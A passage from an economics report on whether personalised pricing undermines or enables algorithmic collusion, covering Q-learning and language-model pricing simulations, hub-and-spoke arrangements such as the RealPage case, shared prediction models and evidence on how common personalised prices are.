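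Personalised pricing could block this correction, because a seller cannot include prices it never sees. Secrecy would then make deliberate collusion easier to cheat on, but it would also make it harder for sellers to discover that their prices are mistakenly high. This is an inference from Wu and Zeevi's results, since the sellers in their model charge all customers the same price. Wu and Zeevi also found that sellers who ignore each other still reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting enough, although the experiments cost them revenue.

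It is hard to say how often such mistakes happen in practice. Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. They also describe work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which programs that had learned to collude in one simulated market stopped colluding when moved to another. A retailer would probably train its software before using it on customers, so this result is a serious objection to treating the simulations as forecasts.

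### Personalised rankings

Price steering can also change what pricing software learns, even though each seller charges all its customers the same price. The effect probably depends on whether cutting its price earns a seller a higher ranking. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, found that rules that show price-cutting sellers to more customers can bring consumers real benefits when the sellers use Q-learning.

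Rankings based on each customer's tastes could have the opposite effect. If fans of A's headphones see them first regardless of price, a price cut moves A up very few people's lists, and its software will learn that cuts bring in little extra business. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) models a market of this type, in which the platform ranks products separately for each consumer to suit its own objective, and a product's position affects how much effort it takes to find. A platform trying to maximise the number of items sold would have reason to favour cheap products, but one trying to maximise its sellers' profits might not.

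Sellers' software can also learn to compete less on something other than price, such as advertising. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers use Q-learning to set both prices and advertising bids. When searching takes a lot of effort for enough consumers, the algorithms learn to bid less for adverts. This lowers the cost of each sale, and prices can end up below the competitive level.

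### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models avoid the slow learning that makes Q-learning hard to take seriously as a threat. Told only to maximise profit, they can reach prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers were Claude models, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers in all-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

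Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and kept it high. But it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its high prices therefore seem to depend little on reliably punishing rivals that undercut it, and it might keep charging them even if it could not see its rivals' prices.

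Lee's agents saw all four prices after every round but had no information about individual customers, so they could not personalise prices. Lee describes a closer parallel, a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by GPT models sold the same two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Customer groups may be harder to divide than products with different costs. But if agents did divide customers this way, each could charge personalised prices within its own group without matching, or even knowing, its rival's prices.

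## How shared data or a shared supplier could join the two

The CMA's reasons for doubting that tacit collusion would work with personalised prices depend on each firm seeing only its own prices. A company that supplied pricing software to both headphone sites could see both sites' prices, including those in emailed vouchers. The software company might help the sites pool their data and personalise prices as an explicit cartel could, but without the sites meeting. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and the competing firms as the spokes.

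### What a hub could do for the headphone sites

A supplier that wanted to run the two sites' prices jointly could do it in five steps:

1. Both sites send the supplier their records of visitors, prices and sales.
2. The supplier uses the combined records to predict what each visitor will pay.
3. When someone visits either site, the supplier recognises her and recommends the same price to both, £100 if she seems keen and £60 if she seems reluctant.
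4. Each site reports the price it actually charged, and the supplier compares it with the recommendation. A secret voucher shows up as a £60 sale to someone who should have paid £100.
5. If a site keeps undercutting, the supplier warns it, cuts it off or recommends lower prices to the other site.

Each site would only need to follow the hub's recommendations and expect the other to do the same. Neither would have to settle on a price for any customer or know what the other was charging. A hub would also stop the sites from confusing mistakes with cheating, because a shared prediction would give both the same price even when the prediction was wrong. The supplier could see prices across the market, while customers would know no more than before about what other people paid.

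Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, compares such a supplier with a more traditional hub, a manufacturer that suggests a retail price to shops. The data company can tailor prices to narrow groups of customers and change them as demand changes, which makes collusion more profitable. Its clients also routinely send it their prices, so Harrington expects monitoring to be "near perfect". A client could send false data, but that would make the recommendations it was paying for worse.

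This is less of a deterrent if the client hides only a little, because leaving 5% of a site's sales out of its records would barely affect the predictions. The supplier would still have a better chance than site B of noticing, because a slow week lowers both sites' sales, while cheating lowers only B's.

Harrington adds that the supplier can punish a client by refusing to serve it. This would not be enough to stop one of the headphone sites from leaving. Suppose the predictions are perfect and each site makes £2,000 a day. If A leaves, it can no longer tell customers apart, but B is still charging the keen ones £100. A could charge everyone slightly less than that and make almost £3,000 a day. To deter A, the supplier would also have to recommend price cuts to B.

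Losing the software makes leaving less attractive, since a site that left but could still tell customers apart would make almost £4,000. Harrington finds more generally that the more useful the software is, the higher the markup the supplier can build into its recommendations before clients leave. A supplier with a more valuable service is therefore better placed to run a cartel.

### Can price discrimination remove the temptation to cheat?

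Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, argues in *Price Discrimination-Driven Algorithmic Collusion* that platforms that set prices for many sellers and can estimate what each customer will pay could make cartels durable. Sellers that gained enough from discriminating together would no longer want to leave the cartel. Price discrimination would then create monopoly power, whereas firms are traditionally thought to need monopoly power before they can discriminate.

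Suppose a platform sets prices for n identical sellers, charges each customer the most they would pay, and shares the profit equally. A seller that leaves loses its customer data and can charge only one price. It can still earn as much as a single-price monopolist, because its price undercuts the platform's for every customer willing to pay more than that price. Staying is more profitable only if perfect price discrimination earns at least n times as much as the best single price.

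For the headphones, discrimination earns £4,000 and the best single price earns £3,000. The ratio is 1.33, so either of the two sites would gain by leaving. If customers' valuations were spread evenly from £40 upwards, the ratio would be exactly 2, and the sites would be indifferent. Ten sellers would need a ratio of 10 to be indifferent.

The platform could also make leaving costly by controlling access to customers. If a headphone site could reach fewer than two-thirds of its customers without the platform, it would make less than £2,000 by leaving and would do better to stay. Mehra wants authorities to give priority to platforms that price-discriminate and make switching hard. These numbers support that priority, because durable cartels of this kind depend more on lock-in than on price discrimination.

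The best reply to Mehra is that a supplier may not want to run a cartel. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, model a supplier that only wants to maximise what it earns from licensing its software. In the model, firms without the software charge the same price in every segment of the market. Firms with it can charge more in segments where demand is strong and less where it is weak. The supplier does not raise the average price above what it would be if each firm could tailor prices by itself.

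A firm will pay no more for pricing software than the software adds to its profits. If the supplier pushed up all its clients' prices, a firm that cancelled would still benefit from its rivals' high prices, so the markup would not make the software worth more. The supplier does make prices vary more between segments than independent firms would. This tempts clients to charge less than it recommends where demand is strong, and more where demand is weak. The supplier deters this by threatening to withdraw the service. Price discrimination therefore does not remove the temptation to depart from the recommended prices, although Mehra suggests it could.

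Harrington and Ortner assume so many firms that no single one affects the supplier's design, which fits apartment rentals much better than two headphone sites. The supplier in their model also has no agreement with its clients. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, accepts that a supplier may sometimes have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level even without its clients' knowledge. (A defendant in private litigation over such software had retained Harrington, though nobody connected with that litigation funded the research with Ortner.)

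*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) uses a similar model to propose a test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software or made them independently. Subscribers' average price should rise as more firms adopt it if they coordinated, and stay the same if they did not. Harrington cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. That looks like the pattern for coordinated adoption, but the test assumes many small firms, and these markets had very few.

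*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds something similar among batteries that sell electricity to the grid using the same companies' bidding software. The software took account of how one battery's bids affected the profits of others, and 83% of this effect was on batteries with different owners. Neither study involved personalised prices, but both suggest that a common supplier can weaken competition between its clients.

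### What the supplier keeps to itself

A supplier that does want its clients to collude may do better by hiding strong demand from them, as in the model by Sugaya and Wolitzky. Their formulas imply that hiding it can make a large difference. Suppose two identical sellers have no costs and a discount factor of 0.5. Busy and slack weeks are equally likely, and at price p the sellers together sell 12 − p units in a busy week and 8 − p in a slack one.

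| | Slack-week price | Busy-week price | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers know demand | 4 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Supplier hides demand | 5 | 5 | 25 |

When the sellers know demand, they have to cut the busy-week price to about 1.5, because at any higher collusive price one of them would gain by undercutting. If the supplier recommends 5 every week and says nothing about demand, neither seller knows which weeks are busy, and both keep to that price. Customers then pay more in both kinds of week, and in slack weeks they pay more than the 4 that a monopolist who knew demand would charge. Miklós-Thal and Tucker found that better forecasts could help consumers by making cheating more tempting, but Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a supplier can withhold the forecasts that would have that effect.

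But this supplier knows about total demand, not individual customers. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that when demand varies between segments but not in total, as in Harrington and Ortner's model, the supplier does best by disclosing everything. This fits the earlier finding that predicting what individuals will pay adds little temptation to cheat when there are many customers. A hub for the headphone sites would probably have more reason to hide a coming Christmas rush than what any one visitor would pay.

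### RealPage

The best-documented hub is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that competing landlords sent RealPage private data every day, including rents on signed leases, lease terms, renewal offers and future occupancy. The data on each apartment also covered discounts, layout and amenities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. RealPage's main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, used the combined data to recommend rents for each floor plan and then for individual apartments. By its own estimate, RealPage had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

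The department also alleges that RealPage worked to make landlords follow the recommendations. As Sugaya and Wolitzky recount, landlords could accept prices in bulk but had to decline them one by one, and RealPage encouraged them to turn on automatic acceptance. If a manager tried to override a price, a RealPage adviser could take the disagreement to the manager's superior. "Guardrails" in the software reduced or blocked some price cuts that its model had proposed. One RealPage executive said landlords who used the software were likely to "move in unison versus against each other".

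RealPage did not show landlords the detailed data behind its recommendations, even when they asked. Sugaya and Wolitzky think this made landlords less likely to override the recommendations, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that this was RealPage's motive. RealPage said it withheld the data because of the legal risk of sharing it.

The software's effect on rents is less clear. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that the rents of landlords using the software fit a model of joint profit maximisation better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. Averaged over time, though, adopting the software had little or no effect on rents. It lowered them sharply during the financial crisis and raised them modestly in other years. Harrington quotes another of Calder-Wang and Kim's findings, that rents could rise for adopters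 and non-adopters alike as more buildings used the software. The average effect of adoption could miss this harm, because it compares adopters with neighbours whose rents may also have risen.

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. In January 2025 it added six large landlords that together ran more than 1.3 million apartments. It claimed that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and use RealPage's software to align rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for the software or tried to. The department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed settlements with the landlords Cortland, Greystar and LivCor and, in November 2025, with RealPage. Another landlord settled in July 2026, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million,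 according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million in its own case, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

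The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks legality depends on whether firms only receive information or agree to charge the recommended price. In 2023 the court hearing the renters' case described landlords as having agreed to set prices using their competitors' data. But in 2025 a US appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels, even though they followed their software's recommendations most of the time. Hovenkamp thinks that decision was wrong. The CMA has opened its own investigation in the hotel sector. Harrington cautions that sharing data with a supplier is weak evidence of an agreement, because a firm can gain from better pricing even if none of its rivals subscribe.

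### Are apartment-level prices personalised?

RealPage's software recommended a rent for each apartment without tailoring it to the renter. If two people asked about the same apartment on the same morning, the software would presumably have recommended the same rent for both. This is a very detailed form of dynamic pricing. The hotel software came a little closer to personalisation, since it was marketed as pricing each room category on factors such as "guests' willingness to pay", but it still priced categories of room and segments of the market.

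Lease renewals are a harder case. A landlord offers a renewal to a particular household, which may accept a higher rent than a newcomer would because it wants to avoid the cost of moving. If the landlord raised the rent for that reason, the increase would probably count as personalised pricing under the CMA's definition, which includes prices set by group. But the department's claims concern landlords sharing data with one another, not estimating what each tenant could afford.

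RealPage is still strong evidence against the CMA's claim that large numbers of prices make coordination impractical, at least where firms share a supplier. If the allegations are right, one company helped competing landlords align the rents of very many different apartments. It could also see rents after discounts, which competitors ordinarily could not.

The allegations do, however, support the CMA's expectation that private discounts would undermine collusion. The department says that RealPage discouraged landlords from negotiating with renters or offering concessions such as a free month's rent, so RealPage apparently saw these private discounts as a threat too. To personalise prices as well, a hub would have to recommend some private discounts and stop others. It could do so by adding data about applicants to its existing data about apartments, though this would probably be harder legally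 than technically.

### Sharing mistakes without a hub

Firms can align their personalised prices even if no supplier collects or checks them. They might buy the same customer data or build on the same pre-trained model, and so misjudge the same people. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm offers a customer either the full price or a fixed discount, based on a prediction of whether the customer would pay the full price. The prediction is correct with probability a.

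The headphone sites fit this model if each can charge only £100 or £60. The full price earns £60 a sale and the discounted price £20. Some customers don't compare the two sites, so a keen customer who could pay £60 at one site still pays £100 at the other with probability σ. If σ is 0.1, a site can expect these profits from one customer:

| Prices at A and B | Keen customer | Reluctant customer |
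|---|---|---|
| Both £100 | £30 each | Nothing |
| A £100, B £60 | A £6, B £18 | A nothing, B £20 |
| Both £60 | £10 each | £10 each |

Jo and colleagues measure how far the firms' mistakes coincide with a number ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the firms always make the same ones. Suppose each site is right about 90% of customers. With 50 keen and 50 reluctant customers a day, moving from separate models (ρ = 0) to a shared one (ρ = 1) has these effects:

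| | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Keen customers paying £100 | 41.4 | 45 |
| Keen customers paying £60 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Reluctant customers who buy | 49.5 | 45 |
| Profit for each site | £1,823 | £1,850 |

With the shared model, the sites make £3,700 between them. A cartel with equally accurate pooled data made the same amount in the earlier example, but these sites have not agreed on anything.

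If both firms follow their predictions and those predictions are imperfect, customers are always worse off when the firms' mistakes are more correlated (Theorem 4.1). More correlation makes the firms charge the same price more often, without changing how often each is right. When their prices differ, a keen customer gets the discount at least half the time, and a reluctant customer can always buy. When their prices match, a keen customer has at most an even chance of getting the discount, and a reluctant one may see £100 at both firms. The theorem holds accuracy fixed, but sharing data might also make predictions more accurate. With perfect predictions, every reluctant customer could buy, but no keen customer would get a discount.

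Firms do not always gain from correlation. A site charging £100 wants its rival to charge £100 too, so that the rival doesn't undercut it. A site charging £60 would also like its rival to charge £100, because it then wins more sales. Correlation helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Write R for the full-price profit divided by the discounted profit, and θ for the share of customers who would pay the full price. Firms prefer more correlation (Theorem 4.2) when

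σ < (Rθ − 1)/(2θ(R − 1)).

For the headphones, R is 3 and θ is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25. If σ were 0.4, each site would lose £27 a day by sharing a model instead of gaining £27. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to share when customers are quick to take a lower price, which is also when competition would otherwise help customers most.

When σ is below this threshold, firms can prefer a shared model to more accurate separate ones (Theorem 5.3). The headphone sites would each make £1,850 with a shared model that was right 90% of the time, and £1,840 with separate models that were right 91% of the time. Jo and colleagues give an example, with θ at 0.75, in which firms prefer a shared model that is right 60% of the time to separate ones that are right 72% of the time. Recalculating from their payoffs gives a slightly lower limit for the separate models' accuracy, 71%. In that example,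 the firms would follow even a shared prediction no better than a coin toss, because each would at least know what the other will charge.

When the shared model labels a visitor keen, site A knows that B will charge her £100. A expects to make £27 by charging £100 too, but only £18.20 by offering the discount, so the immediate profit is reason enough to follow the prediction. Neither site has to detect or punish a price cut, so this isn't collusion in the repeated-game sense, and it doesn't matter that their prices are private.

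But the result depends heavily on the discount being fixed. If A could quote £99, it would win about nine in ten of the keen customers who saw £100 at B, and the usual undercutting would begin. Fixed discounts do exist, and Jo and colleagues mention the offers that Uber and Lyft send to selected riders. The model fits a market with standard vouchers much better than one where software can set any price.

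Jo and colleagues also tested the idea on 2018 census data from California. Two simulated firms, each trained on data about different people, predicted who earned more than $50,000. They could use a random forest, which was more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler method that made the firms' mistakes more alike. When the full price was much more profitable than the discount and customers were sensitive to price, both firms did better with logistic regression. Jo and colleagues set up the two methods to create this trade-off between accuracy and similar mistakes, so the test shows that it can arise but not how often real firms face it.

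Even when sharing is profitable, firms may not start. If both headphone sites had separate models that were right 91% of the time, A would lose about £11 a day by switching alone to the less accurate model. It would gain only once B switched too. Jo and colleagues suggest that making such a costly switch publicly could amount to an invitation to collude.

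## Which pricing software firms have reason to adopt

In most simulations of algorithmic collusion, the researcher chooses the sellers' software and the sellers cannot change it. The CMA thought this left open the crucial question of whether a firm would keep an algorithm that holds prices high if it could earn more by installing one that undercuts rivals. Many of the algorithms that reached high prices in the studies the CMA reviewed were simple enough for a rival to exploit.

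Software that colludes can also be of no use to the first firm that buys it. In a simulation by David Foster, cited by the CMA, several firms selling differentiated products ended up colluding when all of them set prices by the same kind of trial and error, but not when only one large firm did. Calvano and colleagues checked whether their programs could earn more by changing strategy, and in about half the sessions neither could. But that test held the other program's final strategy fixed, whereas installing new software in a real market might set off another round of learning.

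Lee's experiment with language models offers only limited evidence of which model sellers would choose, because Lee assigned the models and sellers could not switch. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. A seller looking only at those profits would pick DeepSeek. But when all four sellers used DeepSeek, they earned much less than when all four used Claude or Gemini. A seller that switched models would also change how the other three behaved.

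### Why both firms personalise

Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, asked which pricing policy two competing firms would choose. Their firms sell to customers in different places, but distance from a firm can also represent how little a customer likes its brand. The transport cost, t, is then how much more a brand's keenest fan would pay for it than for its rival. For the two headphone brands, t is £40.

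Suppose A and B compete, and each decides whether to charge everyone the same price or to personalise with perfect knowledge of its customers. Houba, Motchenkova and Wang (2022), in *Personalized Pricing, Competition and Welfare*, set out the payoffs for two identical firms. With a hundred customers a day, the headphone sites would make these profits:

| | B charges one price | B personalises |
|---|---|---|
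| A charges one price | £2,000 each (t/2) | A £500 (t/8), B £2,250 (9t/16) |
| A personalises | A £2,250 (9t/16), B £500 (t/8) | £1,000 each (t/4) |

The uneven outcomes take some explaining. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Selling Data to a Competitor*, work through the case where only B has data:

1. A posts a price that everyone can see.
2. B quotes each visitor the highest price at which they would still choose B, provided it covers the £40 that the headphones cost.
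3. A keeps only those fans who prefer its brand by more than its markup. If the markup is m pounds, that leaves 50 − 1.25m people, so A earns m(50 − 1.25m). This is greatest when m is 20.
4. A therefore charges £60 and sells 25 pairs, for a profit of £500. B sells to the other 75 people at prices between £40 and £100, averaging £70, and makes £2,250.

A makes £250 more by personalising if B charges one price, and £500 more if B personalises too. Each site therefore personalises whatever the other does, and each makes £1,000 instead of the £2,000 it would make if both charged one price. Their customers gain the £2,000 that the two sites lose in total.

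To avoid this, each site would have to refrain from personalising and trust the other to do the same, which amounts to colluding over software even if they compete on price. How hard that would be depends on whether a site can tell that its rival has started to personalise. If A notices before it sets its next price, B gains only £250 once and then loses £1,000 a day, so the critical discount factor is 0.2. If A doesn't notice and goes on charging £80, B can win every customer that day and make £4,000. The critical discount factor is then 0.67, as Colombo found for an agreement not to personalise.

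The result also depends on the order in which firms set prices. In Thisse and Vives's game, as Gradwohl and Tennenholtz present it, the firm with a single price announces it before its rival makes personal offers. A later paper that borrows Thisse and Vives's title, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, reverses the order and finds that, when customers would not pay much for the product, the firms can settle either on both personalising or on both charging a single price. Aguirre's *Endogenous location and pricing policy* has firms set prices simultaneously and also choose their locations, and finds that a commitment to a single price can succeed.

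The original order seems about right for vouchers. A posts a price on its website, and B reads it before deciding which customers to email vouchers to. The reverse order would require A to see B's private offers before setting its own price.

Houba and colleagues assume that the technology costs nothing, but if it does cost something, the sites may not adopt it. A site that personalises alone gains £250 a day, while one that follows its rival gains £500. If the software and data cost £300 a day, neither site would go first, though each would follow if the other did. Two similar markets could therefore end up with different kinds of pricing, and a modest fall in the cost of software could switch one of them from uniform to personalised prices.

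Some retailers promise everyday low prices or no haggling. CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, suggests that firms make such promises to escape this dilemma. But one firm's promise is not enough, because if A pledged to charge everyone the same while B went on personalising, A would make £500 instead of £1,000. The explanation works only if the pledge persuades B to stop personalising too, or if the firms set prices in an order that allows uniform prices to survive. Retailers may instead make these promises because customers like a price they can trust.

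### When personalising raises profits

The dilemma arises because every customer buys from one site or the other, so personalisation mostly redistributes customers and money. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, allow for any number of firms and for customers who buy nothing. If everyone would buy under a single price, personalisation lowers the firms' total profit and benefits consumers as a group, provided that customers with weak preferences outnumber those with strong ones. If many people would not buy under a single price, the result can reverse.

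Rhodes and Zhou give two reasons why personalised pricing can become more profitable than a single price as costs rise. First, when firms personalise, competition makes them set prices according to their costs, so customers who have a second product worth buying bear all of a cost increase. With a single price, firms absorb some of it. Second, once costs are high enough, some customers value only one firm's product above its cost. That firm has no competition for them and can charge them the most they would pay.

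Suppose the supplier in the headphone example raises its price from £40 to £90. If each site charges a single price, it does best at £105, sells to about 37 of its fans and makes £563. If both sites personalise, they make £875 each. The keenest fans then pay the full value of the headphones, because the other brand is worth less to them than it costs to supply. Buyers gain £563 in total with single prices, but only £250 with personalised ones. Personalised pricing becomes the more profitable option once the supplier charges more than £80. Above that price, single prices also leave some people without headphones.

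This suggests, as a rough guide, that firms have more to gain from personalisation when they sell expensive things that many people decide against than when they sell things nearly everyone buys, such as groceries. CCIA uses this reasoning to argue that personalised grocery prices would help shoppers. That is a fair reading of the model, though CCIA represents companies with a stake in the answer. The model also treats the market as a whole, whereas a shopper with only one supermarket within reach is closer to being a monopolist's customer, even if she is certain to buy food.

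Houba and colleagues find that unequal firms can also disagree about personalisation. Suppose A's supplier charges it only £5 a pair while B still pays £40. If each firm set a single price, A would make £3,337 a day and B £1,003. If both personalised, A would make £3,516 and B only £16. In this example, A gains from personalisation only if its cost advantage is more than about £31 a pair. A large, efficient retailer could therefore gain if the whole market personalised, and would then have no reason to agree to hold back.

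Data sharing is another solution. Suppose again that only B has data, and that B gives A the data on A's own fans but keeps the rest. A can now quote its fans personal prices, so its posted price matters only to B's fans. A can't win any of them at a price above cost, because B sees the posted price and can always beat it. A therefore loses nothing by posting £100. B's fans then have no better alternative, so they pay B the full value of its headphones. A's profit rises from £500 to £1,000, and B's rises from £2,250 to £3,500, as much as B would make in a cartel with perfect data.

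Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that, if customers value the product enough, no other way of sharing the data earns the two firms more in total. If B shared everything, the sites would be back at £1,000 each, so B gains by giving its rival some data but not all. Neither firm has to detect or punish anything, so secret vouchers don't threaten the arrangement. Its weak point is that A would do equally well posting £50 or £100, and Gradwohl and Tennenholtz acknowledge other equilibria with lower posted prices and lower profits.

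### Predicting customers, reacting to rivals, or both

Miklós-Thal and Tucker advise anyone worried about algorithmic collusion to start by asking "What algorithm?" They distinguish software that forecasts demand from software that automates a rule about rivals' prices, such as matching the lowest. Software that predicts what each customer will pay is closely related to the forecasting kind, but in the earlier models it affects collusion differently. A firm can buy software that predicts customers' behaviour, software that reacts to rivals, or a package that does both.

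If the CMA is right that personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion undermine each other, prediction software should still spread. Each firm gains from it whether or not its rivals have it, so firms would adopt it even if that meant losing collusive profits. Learning software may add to those losses, since in the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* too much customer data lowered the sellers' joint profits. Only firms that could already trust each other would choose not to adopt prediction software, mainly where they could see what software their rivals used.

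Firms have different incentives to adopt software that reacts to rivals, because it can raise both firms' profits even if only one has it. Suppose B's software responds to A's price within minutes, while A sets its price by hand once a day. A knows that B will respond to any price cut, so it charges £100, and B's best reply is £90. A makes £2,250 and B £3,125, compared with £2,000 each if they set their prices at the same time. B is just choosing its most profitable response each day, so the sites aren't colluding. But A would gain nothing by buying software that only matched B's speed, unless the two programs then colluded and raised profits to £3,000 each.

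A simple matching rule has an even stronger effect. If A's software always copies B's price, B can't win customers by charging less. Lowering its price from £100 to £90 would leave both sites with fifty customers and reduce B's profit from £3,000 to £2,500. But this works only for prices that A's software can read. If B keeps its posted price at £100 and emails A's fans vouchers to buy at £70, A's software keeps showing £100 and B's profit rises to £4,125.

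A firm that only reacts to rivals can therefore lose customers to one that also predicts how customers will behave. This gives each firm a reason to buy software that does both, using rivals' websites to set the list price and customer data to decide who gets a discount. The CMA's argument implies that once several firms have such software, list prices may stay high, but private discounts should grow until competition has removed most of the margin. Reactive software should keep prices high for longest where sellers can't easily tell customers apart, or where each sale is worth too little to justify a targeted offer.

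This prediction assumes that firms choose software one at a time and in their own interest. A common supplier could sell both functions and stop its clients from using one to undermine the other. Jo and colleagues found that two firms might also prefer prediction models that make the same mistakes.

### What happened when sellers reacted to rivals automatically

Many sellers adopt repricing software for reasons unrelated to collusion. Large sellers on Amazon told the CMA that they had too many products to price by hand and had to respond quickly to competitors. In a study summarised by the CMA, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon and identified about 500 sellers that were probably using algorithms, some of which changed prices hundreds of times a day. These sellers were more likely to win the "Buy Box", where Amazon displays its default offer. The researchers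 could not establish whether the sellers made more profit or how consumers were affected.

Two software suppliers that the CMA interviewed explained how sellers could also use pricing software to reduce competitive pressure, by raising prices at quiet times of day. A seller that tries this loses few sales if its rivals don't raise their prices too. If they do, the higher prices may already be in place when more customers arrive.

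The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which Harrington cites. Stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, but Assad and colleagues had no record of which ones used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance by being better run, so Assad and colleagues predicted adoption from the parent brand's decisions, which depend less on conditions at any one station. Lee notes that where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted the software.

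This result fits Foster's simulation, where collusion required every firm to use the algorithm, better than it fits the headphone example, where one fast site was enough to raise both prices. Stations may already have been watching each other's prices closely, in which case one station's software would have added little. The result does not explain why the first station in each town adopted the software when it brought no extra margin. One possible reason is lower labour costs, since Ecer and Ekmekci note in *Between Efficiency and Illegality* that automation saves retailers the work of analysing and adjusting prices by hand. Firms may buy the software to save money and only later end up in a market where every firm has it.

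Brown and MacKay (2023) reached a different conclusion about one-sided adoption. According to Lee, they showed that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The mechanism resembles the one in the headphone example, where the slower site expects a quick response and so sees less point in cutting its price. The two studies don't have to conflict, because a firm can have software without being faster than its rivals. But they differ on what a firm can expect if it adopts alone, and therefore on whether reactive software needs a critical mass of adopters to raise prices.

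Miklós-Thal and Tucker, with Egor Kudriavtcev, let people choose their own pricing rules, which partly answers the CMA's objection. Over two weeks, MBA students specialising in pricing ran simulated firms in three-firm markets. They did not know who their competitors were or how demand worked. Each student sold in one market where they had to enter every price by hand and in another where they could also use a rule. A rule could match, undercut or exceed the lowest or highest rival price, within limits the student set.

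Prices were above the competitive level in both kinds of market, but higher where students could use rules, and the gap widened in the second week. Prices were usually highest where two or three of the sellers were using rules. "Match the lowest price" was the most popular rule, followed by "undercut the lowest price". If all three sellers undercut each other, the price should collapse, but students prevented this with the minimum-price setting. About 35% of students priced by hand even when they could use rules.

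The experiment was small, and students trained in pricing may see the benefits of matching more quickly than ordinary shopkeepers would. But they chose rules that kept prices up even though nobody told them to collude or assigned them software. Every customer saw the same price, so no student could post a high price for the others to match and then undercut it in private. A version with private vouchers would test the CMA's argument directly.

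The evidence from airlines is weaker. Ecer and Ekmekci describe a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues in which AI adoption was associated with a 2.5% rise in average fares, a 5.5% rise in the cheapest fares, and less variation in fares across routes. If airlines had mainly used AI to charge each passenger what they would pay, some cheap fares should have fallen and fares should have become more varied. But the study compared routes, not passengers on the same flight, so it can't rule out personalised offers.

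### How common personalised prices are

Early searches for personalised prices found very few. In 2012, the UK's Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, found no company setting prices from individual profiles. In the CMA's tests in 2017, car hire on the travel site Opodo once cost £11 more through a cashback site than directly, but the CMA could not reproduce the difference. One quote on Booking.com was also £67 for a logged-out shopper and £61 for a logged-in one, though it was not the lowest quote on offer. The European Commission's 2018 study, which covered flights, hotels, sports shoes and televisions in eight countries, found no systematic price personalisation.

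Hannak and colleagues tested 16 sites in the United States in 2014 and found more personalisation. According to Rhodes and Zhou, 9 of the sites personalised something, though often the order of the results rather than the price. Price differences could be large. The CMA mentions a Paris hotel priced at $633 for one user and $565 in the control search.

These studies are too old to show how common the practice is today. Newer evidence is more informative about what firms can do than about what they charge. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings about companies that supply pricing tools. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and the suppliers had at least 250 clients between them. Ecer and Ekmekci describe the inquiry as an effort to catalogue what data the companies used and where it came from.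 The FTC did not measure how many clients charged different people different prices, and it illustrated its findings with hypothetical examples.

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation of the grocery delivery service Instacart. They had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended the price tests later that month.

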